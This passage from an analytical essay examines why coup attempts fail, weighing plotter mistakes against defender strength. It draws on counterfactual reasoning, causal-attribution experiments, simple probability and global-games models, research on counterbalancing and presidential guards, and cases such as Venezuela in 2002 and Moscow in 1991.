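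- specify clearly what changes and what is supposed to follow;
- combine only assumptions that are consistent with each other;
- change as little of the historical record as possible (the "minimal-rewrite" rule);
- fit well-established theory;
- fit well-established statistical patterns;
- rely on generalisations that also make testable predictions about other cases.

The consistency rule excludes a lot of popular criticism of failed plotters, such as the claim that they should have both recruited more officers and kept the secret better. An analyst who assumes a larger plot must also assume a higher risk of a leak. Suppose, for illustration, that each recruit independently has a 1% chance of informing. A plot with 100 recruits then has a 63% chance of a leak (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and one with 200 has an 87% chance.

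The rules about theory and statistics are harder to satisfy. Levy admits that his field has few well-established laws, and accepts weaker generalisations if they have support outside the case being studied. Even the popular belief that capturing the president decides a coup has had little testing. Levy trusts predictions less as the chain of events lengthens, which gives coup counterfactuals an advantage over most historical ones. Asking who would have held the palace by morning involves a much shorter chain than asking whether Europe would have stayed at peace.

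The minimal-rewrite rule is the most important of the six. Changing one small thing makes it easier to tell what that thing did. In the case of Sudan in 1976, an analyst need only imagine that President Numeiri's plane landed on time. Levy adds that a rewrite is better if the imagined event was more likely beforehand than the real one, and an on-time landing presumably was.

But imagining away the army outside Khartoum, which retook the city, requires a larger change. Its loyalty came from years of appointments, purges and pay, and a Sudan without those would differ in many other ways. Levy makes the same point about political systems and institutions in general. If analysts consider only small changes, they will keep testing mistakes and accidents but hardly ever the defender's strength. Readers could then overestimate how much mistakes shape history, just because mistakes are easy to imagine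 away.

The historian Paul Schroeder asks what it would have taken to get a different result, rather than making one small change and looking at what follows. He concludes that avoiding the First World War would have required too many changes, each too difficult. The same question applies to a coup. The defender was strong if the plotters would have needed a punctual aeroplane, the police and two more brigades to succeed, but weak or lucky if the aeroplane alone would have been enough. This method still involves guesswork, but it takes the defender into account.

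Levy also warns against treating a small change with a large effect as the most important cause. A receiver who drops the winning pass at the end of a football game changes the result, but so do many earlier plays that nobody remembers.

### Why the blunder gets the blame

Even people who agree that the blunder and the loyal garrison were both necessary for the coup to fail will usually say that the blunder caused the failure. Hitchcock and Knobe have a good explanation of why. They describe an experiment about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Both administrative assistants and professors take them, but only the assistants are allowed to. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message.

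The professor and the assistant were both necessary for the shortage to happen. But on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), people gave an average of 5.2 to the statement that the professor caused the problem and 2.8 to the same statement about the assistant.

Hitchcock and Knobe think this happens because people imagine some alternatives more readily than others. When something abnormal happens, people imagine that something more normal had happened instead, and if that would have changed the outcome, they call the abnormal event the cause. An event can be abnormal because it is unusual or because it breaks a rule. People rarely imagine a normal event not happening, so they tend not to notice that it mattered too.

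To test whether people were just blaming the professor, Hitchcock and Knobe ran a study with 3,422 people, 327 of whom were philosophy professors or had doctorates in philosophy. In one story, a machine short-circuits when a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time, though only the black wire is supposed to touch it. Nobody thinks a wire is morally at fault, but people still agreed more that the red wire caused the short-circuit (4.9, against 2.7 for the black wire). The philosophers showed the same pattern.

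The blunder in a failed coup is like the red wire in Hitchcock and Knobe's example, because it departs from what is supposed to happen. A competent officer should know where the palace is, so people imagine him finding it. They don't imagine the guards failing to defend it, because defending it is their job. Hitchcock and Knobe also cite an unpublished study in which people read about a card game and said how it could have ended differently. They were much more inclined to improve the losing hand than to worsen the winning one, which is very close to what commentators do with failed plotters.

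If this is right, defenders should get credit mainly when they do something unusual. Accounts of a coup should mention crowds that stand in front of tanks but mostly leave out soldiers who report for duty as usual. In a country where troops often join coups, though, a loyal garrison might get most of the credit. These experiments used short invented stories, so they don't show how large the effect is in histories of real coups. But the tendency appeared even among philosophers, which suggests that expertise alone won't remove it.

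Hitchcock and Knobe defend the habit of singling out abnormal factors as useful, because these are usually the best ones to change. A student who fails a test after a night of drinking should think about the drinking, not about how a lion might have eaten the teacher. Focusing on the mistake likewise helps someone planning another coup, who can avoid repeating it. It is less useful to a government. If the guards would have won anyway, or if the mistake was fatal only because they were there, the government most needs to preserve their routine loyalty, which the popular account of the coup leaves out.

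### Why the shares add up to more than 100%

Even an analyst who avoided all these problems and knew the exact chance of failure in every situation could not say how much of the failure was due to the mistake and how much to the defender. The following invented numbers show why.

| Chance that the coup fails | No mistake | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Weak defender | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Strong defender | 0.4 | 0.9 |

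In 100 hypothetical attempts where the plotters make the mistake against a strong defender, 90 fail. Without the mistake, only 40 would have failed, so the mistake accounts for 50 of the 90 failures, or 56%. With the mistake but a weak defender, only 30 would have failed, so the defender's strength accounts for 60 of the 90, or 67%. Before rounding, the two shares add up to 122%.

The arithmetic is correct. Each share includes some coups that failed only because the mistake and the strong defender were both present. The number of these coups depends on how many failures were overdetermined, which cannot be calculated from the four probabilities. If mistakes and strong defenders never help the plotters, the number of overdetermined failures could be anything from 0 to 20.

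| What would have turned the failure into a success | Failures, if none are overdetermined | Failures, if 20 are overdetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Only correcting the mistake | 20 | 0 |
| Only a weaker defender | 30 | 10 |
| Either change alone | 30 | 50 |
| Both changes together, but neither alone | 0 | 20 |
| Neither change, nor both together | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 90 |

In both columns, correcting the mistake alone would have made 50 of the failed coups succeed, and a weaker defender alone would have made 60 succeed. But between 30 and 50 of the failures appear in both counts. For those coups, the question of whether the mistake or the defender caused the failure has no answer, even with perfect knowledge of the probabilities.

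The best-known way to make the shares add up is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. Here the gain is the 0.8 rise in the chance of failure, from 0.1 to 0.9. The mistake raises that chance by 0.2 if it is added first (from 0.1 to 0.3) and by 0.5 if it is added after the strong defender (from 0.4 to 0.9), so its share is the average, 0.35. By the same procedure, the defender's strength gets 0.45, the average of 0.3 and 0.6, and the two shares sum to 0.8.

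The mistake alone adds 0.2 and the strong defender alone adds 0.3, but together they add 0.8. The Shapley rule splits the extra 0.3 equally, which gives 0.35 to the mistake and 0.45 to the defender. This split is only a convention, because no fact about the coups favours it over other rules, such as dividing the 0.8 in proportion to the separate effects, which would give 0.32 and 0.48.

The Shapley figure is also a poor guide to how much a more careful plotter would gain. Avoiding the mistake lowers the chance of failure by 0.5 against the strong defender and by 0.2 against the weak one. The 0.35 figure is correct only as an average across attempts, and only if half of them face strong defenders.

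A convention can still be useful when someone has to divide responsibility, as a court does when it decides who pays damages. Strassfeld's *Causal Comparisons* examines several meanings of the claim that one cause was more important than another, to see whether courts could use them to apportion legal responsibility. People who study coups have no damages to divide, so they can report the effect of the mistake against each defender.

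### When causal shares have a meaning

Dividing credit between causes sometimes makes sense. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, compares two pairs of builders. If two men each lay bricks, counting the bricks shows how much of the wall each man built. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Lewontin, a geneticist, was writing about genes and environment, and argued that no one can say how many inches of a man's height are due to each.

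*Apportioning causal responsibility*, a 1988 paper (Sober 2010), starts with a case in which responsibility can be divided between causes. It makes sense to ask whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity, because physics has a separate law for the force each produces, and the forces add together.

If ten rebel tanks fail to reach the capital, six because loyal aircraft destroyed them and four because they got lost, the aircraft account for 60% of the missing tanks but not necessarily for 60% of the defeat. If the rebels needed eight of the ten tanks to win, losing either group would have been enough to defeat them.

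Shares would have a clear meaning if the last cell in the table of probabilities were 0.6 instead of 0.9. The mistake would then add 0.2 to the probability of failure against either defender, and a strong defender would add 0.3 with or without the mistake. The mistake would account for 40% of the total increase and strength for 60%, whichever was counted first. But this requires a mistake to do the same damage against a weak defender as against a strong one, which is hard to believe of most mistakes.

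When causes interact, researchers often turn from single cases to whole populations and ask how much of the *variation* in outcomes is due to each cause. Lewontin objects that the answer depends on which population they study. Suppose, using the probabilities in the table, that half of all attempts involve the mistake and that half face a strong defender, whether or not they involve the mistake. By the standard method, analysis of variance, defender strength accounts for 58% of the variation in the chance of failure, the mistake for 35%, and their interaction for the rest. If 90% of attempts face a strong defender instead, and the four probabilities stay the same, the share for strength falls to 24% and the share for the mistake rises to 73%.

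Differences between defenders explain less of the variation in the second population because the defenders are more alike, not because they matter less. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, goes further than Lewontin and argues that the method is a poor measure of causal strength even for a whole population. At the very least, a researcher who found that mistakes explained 73% of the variation in coup outcomes could not conclude that most failed coups would have succeeded with better execution. In this second population, about 61 of every 100 attempts fail, and 37 would still fail if nobody made the mistake.

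## How defender strength decides which mistakes are fatal

In 1969 Muammar Gaddafi and his fellow conspirators got lost on their way to seize power from the king of Libya, but they still took the country. Jonathan Powell and Salah Ben Hammou, who have investigated more than 500 coup events, use this example in *Mission Implausible* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) to argue that blunders are common in coups. Tank crews also got lost in Dacca in December 1975, and that coup collapsed. Getting lost doesn't defeat a coup by itself, and much depends on what the defender does in the meantime.

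### A simple model

Suppose plotters make *m* mistakes in an average attempt, and each mistake has a probability *q* of being fatal, meaning that it would defeat the attempt even if the plotters did everything else right. A stronger defender makes *q* higher.

If mistakes are independent of each other and nothing else can defeat the attempt, the plotters win whenever none of their mistakes is fatal. The average number of fatal mistakes is *m* times *q*, and the chance of having none is:

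P(success) = exp(−*mq*)

This treats the number of mistakes as a Poisson variable, the usual model for counts of independent events. The table shows what happens to plotters who average five mistakes.

| Chance that each mistake is fatal (*q*) | Successes per 100 attempts | Failures with one fatal mistake | Failures with two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (weak defender) | 90 | 9 | under 1 |
| 0.14 | 50 | 35 | 16 |
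| 0.5 (strong defender) | 8 | 21 | 71 |

(Some rows do not add up to 100 because of rounding.) Equally careless plotters win nine times in ten against the weak defender and about one time in twelve against the strong one.

The last two columns matter for the counterfactual test because correcting one mistake rescues an attempt only if no other mistake was fatal. Against the weak defender, nearly every failure has a single fatal mistake, so a historian who thinks the plotters would have won if they had found the palace is probably right. Against the strong defender, more than three-quarters of the failures have at least two fatal mistakes, and those attempts would still have failed if any one of them had been corrected.

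Neither assumption behind the formula is quite true. Mistakes tend to cluster, because a plotter who forgets the ammunition is more likely to forget the map. Suppose that half of all plots make no mistakes and the other half average ten. The overall average is still five, but with *q* at 0.14 the success rate is 62% instead of 50%, because a careless plot can make several fatal mistakes and still count as only one failure.

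The other assumption leaves out opposition, so it implies that plotters who make no mistakes always win, though some defenders would beat them anyway. A fuller version multiplies exp(−*mq*) by the chance that a competent attempt would win. A success rate of 50% could then mean that competent attempts always win and mistakes ruin half of all attempts, or that half of all attempts face an unbeatable defender and mistakes hardly matter.

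Even without that complication, a list of successes and failures is only enough to estimate the product *mq*. Half of all attempts succeed when *mq* is about 0.69. That could mean that clumsy plotters average 20 mistakes each against weak defenders, with 3.5% of the mistakes fatal, or that careful plotters average one mistake each against strong defenders, with a 69% chance that a mistake is fatal. Anyone who infers from the 50% figure that plotters are incompetent has assumed a value for *q*, probably without noticing.

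### How defenders cause mistakes

A strong defender can also raise *m*. Plotters who fear discovery recruit fewer people, rehearse less and avoid writing the plan down. *Coup-proofing* (Jin, 2024) describes how rulers set several security agencies to watch the army, each reporting separately to the leader, which makes it harder for plotters to recruit sympathisers and develop their plans. Dividing the armed forces has a similar effect. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, the leaders of a unified military can often meet without arousing suspicion, whereas the leaders of rival forces rarely meet. Plotters may then have to announce their coup and hope for support they haven't been promised.

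An alarm does more damage by making plotters hurry, as the tip-off may have done in Turkey in 2016.

Suppose a ruler's new security measures double *q* from 0.14 to 0.28. The plotters' chance of success falls from 50% to 25% if they still make five mistakes, and to 11% if secrecy and haste lead them to make eight. A historian who counted eight mistakes instead of five might well conclude that these plotters were less competent than earlier ones, although they could be the same people.

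Some of the extra errors don't count as execution mistakes under the competence standard. If nobody could have inspected the palace defences without alerting the guards, a competent plotter would have known no more about them. But haste also makes people overlook things they know, and a coder should mark those oversights as mistakes. "Plotter error" then accurately describes what happened but is a poor guide to preventing it, because a more careful group would have been in the same hurry.

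### Defenders make mistakes too

Defenders often waste their chances, as Grenada's force did when it ignored the warning in 1979. Sheikh Mujib of Bangladesh made his mistake over a longer period. He feared his army and built up a militia of 30,000 men to balance it, but he never created a guard for himself. In August 1975 junior officers led two battalions into the capital. Some rebels besieged the militia in its stations while others broke into Mujib's residence, met no organised resistance and killed him.

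In the model, a defender's lapses lower *q*. Plotters win 8% of the time against the strong defender in the table. If this defender randomly misses 60% of the chances to exploit a fatal mistake, *q* falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and the plotters win 37% of the time. If the defender instead sleeps through 60% of attempts and is fully alert for the rest, the plotters win 63% of the time. Scattered lapses help the plotters less because a defender who misses one opening may still catch the next.

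The size of a ruler's forces is therefore a poor measure of defender strength. Mujib's militia was large, but it did little to protect him on the morning of the coup.

### Evidence from rival forces and palace guards

If the model is roughly right, coups should fail more often against rulers who have prepared for them. The best-studied preparation is *counterbalancing*. Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic* describes this as dividing the state's armed power among competing organisations, such as a presidential guard, militarised police or a militia, which answer to the regime outside the military chain of command.

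The political scientist Erica De Bruin tested whether counterbalancing works, using a dataset of security forces and sixteen case studies. In *Preventing Coups d’état*, De Bruin (2018) found that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance, but that these rulers do not face fewer attempts. Creating a new force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year. In *6+1 Questions*, De Bruin (2021) describes the data for the later book, which covered 110 countries over fifty years and drew on more than 2,200 sources. De Bruin included rulers who fell, while many earlier studies had looked mainly at rulers who counterbalanced and survived, which makes it hard to know whether counterbalancing saved them.

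De Bruin's case studies cover sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed. Counterbalancing worked mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist, since a new regime might disband or demote them. Obstacles to coordination between forces mattered much less. This suggests that strong defenders win more by fighting back than by making plots harder to organise. But sixteen cases are few, and defenders can also cause mistakes other than poor coordination, such as those plotters make when they start too early.

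Other researchers' results are more mixed. Powell (2012), in *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, expected counterbalancing to work by obstructing coordination. By Jin's account, Powell found no significant link between the number of ground combat organisations and coup outcomes, but did find that coups succeeded less often where paramilitary forces existed. Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, argued that dividing the military helps only up to about two equally strong organisations, after which the risk may rise again. Their data for 1975 to 1999 strongly supported this pattern for coup attempts but not for coup outcomes. These differences could come from how each study counts forces, since a provincial militia and a palace guard are very different obstacles.

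Failed coups can also cause counterbalancing. Kyzym (2025), in *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, compared changes in counterbalancing after failed coups with changes elsewhere and found that dictators counterbalance moderately more after a failure. A country with unusually clumsy plotters could therefore end up with both many failed coups and many security forces, even if the forces did nothing to stop the coups. That would make the effect of defender strength look larger than it is.

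Matthews focused more narrowly on how much capturing the leader matters and whether a presidential guard prevents it. The data cover 387 coup attempts from 1950 to 2017, of which 193 succeeded. For each attempt, Matthews used news reports, biographies and histories to establish whether the plotters detained the leader at any point. The statistical models adjusted for factors including the country's wealth, its military spending and whether a general led the coup.

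| Situation | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| Coup succeeds if the plotters capture the leader | 84% |
| Coup succeeds if they do not | 25% |
| Plotters capture the leader if there is no presidential guard | 56% |
| Plotters capture the leader if there is one | 28% |

Failing to capture the leader is therefore a serious setback, but a quarter of the plotters who fail to do it still win. If this failure caused the whole gap between the 84% and 25% success rates, it would turn about 70% of would-be successes into failures. The true figure is probably lower, because some captures are a result of winning. Matthews counts a capture at any stage of the coup, and a president whose army has already deserted is easier to catch.

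The finding about guards is somewhat more convincing, because rulers set up their guards before the coup began. Guards also reduced captures in coups led by generals, from 69% to 39%, so the result does not come only from guards facing weaker plotters. But Matthews excluded attempts in which the guard took part. That is reasonable for measuring what loyal guards do, but it makes guards look safer than they are. An article in the Journal of Democracy describes how the presidential guard led the 2023 coup in Niger.

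Combining the two estimates gives a rough idea of how much a loyal guard protects a ruler. If the guard cut the plotters' chance of capturing the leader from 56% to 28%, their chance of success would fall from about 58% to about 42%. In the model, this is equivalent to raising *mq* from 0.55 to 0.87. The calculation may overstate the guard's effect because it assumes that capture causes success, but it also ignores anything else the guard does.

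The November 1960 coup attempt in Saigon shows how a guard can make a delay fatal. Rebel officers seized the broadcasting stations, occupied the army headquarters and closed the airport, but President Ngo Dinh Diem's guard kept them out of the palace. Diem's staff called for help, and two loyal divisions arrived from outside the city and surrounded the rebels. The delay would have mattered much less without those reinforcements.

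Kenya's failed coup of 1982 can easily be attributed to plotter error alone or defender strength alone. Small Wars Journal repeats the common verdict that a "comedy of errors" defeated the plotters, while De Bruin's book treats President Moi's Kenya as a case in which counterbalancing affected the outcome. Both can be right if the errors were fatal because of Moi's forces.

### Mistakes in coups that succeeded

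To find out whether a type of mistake defeats coups, researchers need to compare how often it occurs in failed and successful coups. If plotters got lost in a tenth of failed coups and a tenth of successful ones, getting lost would not be associated with failure.

Counting the mistakes in successful coups can also show whether plotters make many mistakes that are rarely fatal or few that usually are, which a list of outcomes can't show. In the model, the average number of mistakes in successful coups is *m*(1 − *q*). The rows below all have a success rate of 50%.

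| Average mistakes (*m*) | Chance that each is fatal (*q*) | Mistakes per successful coup | Mistakes per failed coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 0.035 | 19.3 | 20.7 |

If successful plotters made hardly any mistakes, the first row would be closest to the truth, and most mistakes would be fatal. If they made nearly as many as failed plotters, mistakes would be common and mostly harmless. In every row, failed plotters make 1.4 more mistakes than successful ones, so counting mistakes in failed coups alone would not show how much worse the failed plotters were.

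Nobody seems to have counted the mistakes that successful plotters make. The examples from Libya, and from Iran in 1953, where the plotters won despite a leak, show that some winners make mistakes, but they are too few to show how many winners usually make. Historians also have less reason to look for errors in a coup that worked, so even a careful count would probably underestimate the winners' mistakes.

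### Venezuela, April 2002

The plotters in the coup against President Hugo Chávez of Venezuela removed him but lost power within two days. On 11 April a huge opposition march headed for the presidential palace, and 19 people died in the violence that followed. Senior officers turned against Chávez and took him into custody. The next day Pedro Carmona, the head of the main business federation, swore himself in as president. Loyal soldiers brought Chávez back soon afterwards. The seven-day rule classes the coup as a failure, and it is one of the failures in which the plotters had captured the leader.

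*Ousted from Office for 47 Hours* (Blonk, 2022) recounts a series of blunders recalled by Gary Maybarduk, an American diplomat who ran the embassy's political and economic sections at the time. The generals never got Chávez to sign a resignation. Carmona dissolved the National Assembly and the Supreme Court. He and the generals then met at an army base without posting guards, and a company of soldiers arrested them all after they had argued about who would get which ministry. "I often want to teach a course on how not to conduct a coup," Maybarduk says. Small Wars Journal adds that the plotters failed to disarm the National Guard.

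The plotters made most of these mistakes after taking power, and the mistakes would not have been fatal against every defender. Meeting without guards is harmless if no company loyal to the president is nearby. An unsigned resignation matters only if the president still has supporters who would act on learning that he never resigned. Chávez had such supporters, including the commander of a parachute unit in a nearby city, who publicly demanded his return.

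Dissolving the assembly looks like the plainest blunder. One member of the opposition coalition later called it idiotic, but recalled that everyone had applauded at the time. The Venezuelan political scientist Anibal Romero told the *Los Angeles Times* that Carmona was in a trap. Carmona could not govern with an assembly full of Chávez's supporters, but dissolving it would make him look anti-democratic. On that view, the defender had caused the mistake, or at least removed the good alternatives. Even so, Carmona could have done much less. He also suspended the elected governors and mayors.

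Carmona may have been about to correct the error. On 13 April the American ambassador urged him to restore the assembly and the court, and according to Maybarduk he replied that the ambassador was probably right. The soldiers arrested him before he could do much about it. A slower defender would have given him more time, so the speed of the response affects which mistakes are fatal.

Chávez made serious mistakes too. People in Caracas had talked openly of a coup for months, and the American embassy later said it had warned him and he had ignored the warning. On the day of the march, he ordered the army to carry out an emergency plan to control the city. His commanders refused, and the order helped turn them against him. These mistakes let the coup succeed for two days, until the plotters' own errors helped him recover.

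It is uncertain how much credit should go to the soldiers and how much to the crowds. Blonk's introduction describes Chávez's supporters surrounding the palace, but Maybarduk never saw any pictures of the large demonstrations reported at the army base. He was speaking five years later about days when he had barely slept and the embassy had lost contact with the military. Venezuelan politicians did not settle the matter either. Cannon (2004), in *Venezuela, April 2002*, assesses opposing reports on the coup from within the National Assembly.

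### Mistakes that are fatal against any defender

One objection to all this is that some mistakes, such as plotters blowing themselves up, would ruin a coup whoever the defender was.

Setting a minimum for *q* lets the model include mistakes that are fatal against any defender. If 2% of mistakes are of this kind, plotters who average five mistakes fail about 10% of the time against even the weakest defender, so their success rate can't rise above about 90% unless they make fewer mistakes.

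Mistakes that would be fatal against any defender explain a large share of failures only when the defender is weak. If 2% of all mistakes are of this kind, they make up half of the fatal mistakes against a defender weak enough that only 4% are fatal, but one in 25 against a defender strong enough that 50% are. A researcher looking for coups that failed purely through incompetence should therefore study failures against weak defenders, which have fewer other explanations.

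The 2% figure is invented, and the real one is hard to estimate. Coups have succeeded despite several setbacks that look fatal in any circumstances, such as getting lost in Libya and the leaks in Iran and Grenada. There are probably few mistakes that no plotter could survive. If everyone who could stop the coup accepts it, hardly anything can go wrong. In a passage quoted by The Strategy Bridge, De Bruin writes that plotters who can coordinate widely beforehand may not need to move any troops, and can simply announce that they have taken power.

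## Miscoordination and the expected strength of the regime

Plotters who simply announce that they have won need other officers to believe them. Naunihal Singh, a political scientist who interviewed Ghanaian officers about coups, thinks that officers' beliefs about each other decide most coups, including those in which troops do move. If so, a coup can fail against a weak government because the officers who could have toppled it each expected the others to stay out. This miscoordination is hard to separate from defender strength because officers base their guesses about each other partly on how strong the government looks.

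### Battles, elections and coordination games

Singh, in *Seizing Power*, a 2014 book on why coups succeed or fail, compares three pictures of a coup.

If a coup is a battle, the side with more force and better tactics wins. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, links this view with Edward Luttwak's coup handbook, which stresses secrecy, speed and good intelligence. Singh objects that both sides want to govern the country afterwards, so they are reluctant to fight a destructive war. The losing side usually surrenders or runs.

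Singh rejects the view that a coup is like a violent election, won by the side with more support, partly because politics mattered little to most of the officers he interviewed. In an article for the political science site Good Authority, he adds that coups were no less likely to succeed against governments that were probably popular, such as democracies and governments of fast-growing economies. This evidence is indirect, because nobody polled most of these countries at the time.

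Singh himself treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person wants to do whatever the others are doing. He uses the "battle of the sexes" version, in which two people want to spend the evening together but disagree about where to go. Officers may likewise disagree about who should govern, but most would accept either side's victory to avoid shooting at each other, so they join the side they expect to win.

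This means that plotters need to be good at bluffing officers into thinking that most of the army has already joined. Singh calls this "making a fact", as Sutton (2016) explains in a review of the book. Plotters usually try to do it by seizing the main radio station. They should then claim that nearly everyone in the military supports them and that any resistance is minor, and if enough officers believe the claim, it becomes true.

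How an analyst thinks of coups affects how they label a failure. Hugo Chávez led a failed coup in Venezuela in 1992, ten years before plotters briefly removed him as president. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Singh thinks the 1992 attempt had widespread support and failed because its leaders sent a garbled message. An analyst who thinks of coups as battles might not even record what Chávez said, whereas Singh treats the message as an execution mistake that caused miscoordination.

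### The evidence from Ghana and from 471 attempts

Singh's dataset covers 471 coup attempts worldwide from 1950 to 2000. His definition, quoted in Anderson's *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (2016), requires that an attempt involve soldiers, police or security forces, and excludes conspiracies and mercenary attacks. He uses the seven-day rule for success, but also requires the new government to be substantively different.

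Two patterns in these data support the coordination explanation. Coups led by senior officers succeed more often than coups from the middle or lower ranks. Singh attributes this to generals being more believable when they claim to speak for the army. Coups are also more likely to succeed in countries where earlier ones did, presumably because officers there expect success.

Neither pattern is strong evidence for Singh's view over the alternatives. Sutton points out that generals may win because they command more firepower, as the battle picture predicts. The Strategy Bridge doubts that a history of failed coups would discourage officers from following a new leader they respect, since they could easily blame the earlier failures on incompetent plotters. A country's coup record could also reflect a government that has been consistently strong or weak.

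The interviews are more direct evidence, because Singh could ask officers why they chose a side. He spent 300 hours with participants in ten Ghanaian coup attempts, and the book examines seven attempts between 1967 and 1981 in detail. Officers told him they were unwilling to sacrifice their men for a lost cause, which also helps explain why so many coups involve little bloodshed. But an officer who backed the winner out of ambition might give the same explanation afterwards.

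One of the Ghanaian cases does not fit the theory well. In 1967, plotters took control of the messaging and created what Singh calls a "fog of coup", which discouraged senior officers from resisting. Some loyal mid-level officers then confronted and arrested the plotters. The Strategy Bridge reasonably concludes that loyalty mattered more than messaging in this case.

Orbach mainly objects that seven of Singh's eight case studies come from one country and that the dataset leaves out everything before 1950. His own counterexample is the attempt of July 1944 to kill Adolf Hitler and overthrow the Nazi regime. While Hitler's fate was unclear, the conspirators swayed many officers by assuring them that the whole army had joined the coup. The conspirators kept repeating this after the radio announced that Hitler was alive, but officers no longer believed them. Both sides assumed that ordinary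 soldiers were too devoted to Hitler to follow their generals against him.

This supports Singh's view that officers watch each other, but it shows why good messaging isn't always enough. The plotters of 1944 could not persuade soldiers to give up their loyalty to Hitler, so the regime's strength limited what anyone could make officers believe. The same may be true of Turkey in 2016, where the rebels lost even though they took over a television station and broadcast to the nation, much as Singh would have advised.

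### Moscow, August 1991

The failure of the Soviet coup of August 1991 is hard to explain with most theories of coups. The Strategy Bridge notes that all the high-level officers supported it. Its leaders had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, who led the resistance from the parliament building in Moscow. The coup also came from the very top, and Singh's statistics suggest that such coups usually succeed.

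According to Orbach's account of the book, Singh thinks Yeltsin's side won through misinformation, which persuaded the public, the army and politicians that the plotters were decrepit old men without support and that soldiers were deserting them in large numbers. The plotters began to doubt themselves. They cancelled a planned attack on the parliament at the last moment, almost certain that their troops would not obey, and the coup collapsed soon afterwards.

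If the troops would have obeyed, this is a very clear case of miscoordination. The plotters had enough force to win and lost because they wrongly believed they couldn't use it. But they may have been right about their troops. Demonstrators, pictured on the cover of ICNC's monograph on civil resistance, had gathered around the parliament. Soldiers might have refused to shoot civilians, whichever side they expected to win. In that case the coup met real opposition, and the plotters avoided only a public mutiny by cancelling the attack.

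Nobody can be sure which it was, because the order never went out. This is a general difficulty with Singh's theory, because when expectations decide a coup early, they prevent the confrontation that would have shown what each side could do.

Singh does not explain every coup failure by expectations. He says the apparent coup in Lesotho in 2014 failed because South Africa sent the prime minister home with an armed police escort.

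### A model of officers guessing about each other

Singh doesn't specify how weak a government must look before officers expect a coup to succeed. A branch of game theory called *global games* defines this threshold precisely. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026) turned a well-known global game into a statistical model and fitted it to data on coups in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*.

The regime's strength, θ, is the share of potential participants who must join for the coup to win. At a strength of 0.6, 60% must join. A regime at zero or below falls even if nobody joins, and a regime above 1 survives even if everybody does. Baker and colleagues call the participants "citizens", but allow that they could be officers.

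Each officer decides whether to join the coup. An officer who stays out gains and loses nothing. One who joins gains a benefit *b* if the coup succeeds and suffers a loss if it fails. Baker and colleagues set this loss to 1, so *b* is the benefit of success relative to the loss from failure.

Nobody knows the regime's strength exactly. Each officer receives a private signal of it, such as the mood in his own barracks. The signal is the true strength plus a random error of typical size σ.

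Officers join if their signal falls below some cutoff. When the regime is stronger, fewer officers receive a signal that low, so fewer join. At one strength, θ\*, just enough officers join to win. The coup succeeds if the regime's strength is at or below θ\* and fails otherwise.

The threshold can be found from the fact that an officer whose signal is exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between joining and staying out. If *P* is the chance of success as he sees it, then *P* times *b* must equal (1 − *P*) times 1, so *P* = 1/(1 + *b*). He therefore needs a 50% chance of success if the gain from success equals the loss from failure, and a 25% chance if the gain is three times the loss.

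Now suppose the signals are extremely precise. This officer knows the regime's strength almost exactly, but not whether the other officers' signals are slightly above or slightly below his own. As far as he can tell, the share who join is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The chance that it reaches θ\* is therefore 1 − θ\*. Setting this equal to 1/(1 + *b*) gives the threshold:

θ\* = *b*/(1 + *b*)

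The threshold is 0.5 when *b* is 1 and 0.75 when *b* is 3. Everyone joins against a regime below the threshold, and nobody joins against one above it.

With *b* at 1, a regime of strength 0.6 survives, although full participation would topple it and every officer has a signal showing this. An officer whose signal is above 1 stays out because he thinks the regime is unbeatable. An officer whose signal is exactly 1 expects about half the others to have higher signals and stay out, and since toppling this regime would take everyone, he stays out too. Officers with slightly lower signals can work this out and do the same. The same reasoning applies to successively lower signals down to 0.5, where an officer who expects about half the others to join has an even chance of winning.

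### Is the 0.6 regime strong or lucky?

The survival of the 0.6 regime counts as miscoordination under the definition used for coding failed coups, because the officers who stayed home could have won if they had all taken part. But each of them was right to stay out given that the others did, so none of them made a mistake.

The counterfactual test gives more than one cause for the coup's failure. The coup would have won if everyone had joined. It would also have won if the regime's strength had been 0.5, or if the benefit had been 1.5, which raises the threshold to 0.6. An analyst could correctly blame the officers' failure to act together, the regime's strength or the low benefit.

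Whether the failure also counts as opposition depends on what competent plotters could have done about it. In this model they can do nothing, because all the information is private and there is no radio station to seize. On Singh's account, a convincing broadcast gives everyone the same news and lets each officer know that the others have heard it. If all the officers knew that the strength was 0.6, and all knew that the others knew, each would join only if they expected the others to, so it would be stable for everyone to join or for nobody to. A good broadcast might persuade them to join. If competent plotters could have made such a broadcast, the failure was miscoordination and not opposition. If officers would have ignored any broadcast, as they ignored the assurances of 1944, it was both.

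In the model, a ruler can also become harder to overthrow without adding soldiers. If the penalty for failed plotters is *k* instead of 1, the threshold becomes *b*/(*b* + *k*). With *b* at 1, doubling the penalty from 1 to 2 lowers the threshold from one half to one third, so the coup fails against regimes of strength 0.4 that would otherwise have fallen. Defender strength, in the sense of how much plotters must get right, therefore includes the penalty as well as θ.

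### Why outcomes don't reveal how much officers knew

Precise signals make participation all or nothing, which is unrealistic, since thousands of soldiers took part in the failed Turkish coup. With noisier signals, some officers join coups that fail and others stay out of coups that succeed. Knowing how noisy real officers' signals are would show how much confusion about the regime's strength affects who joins.

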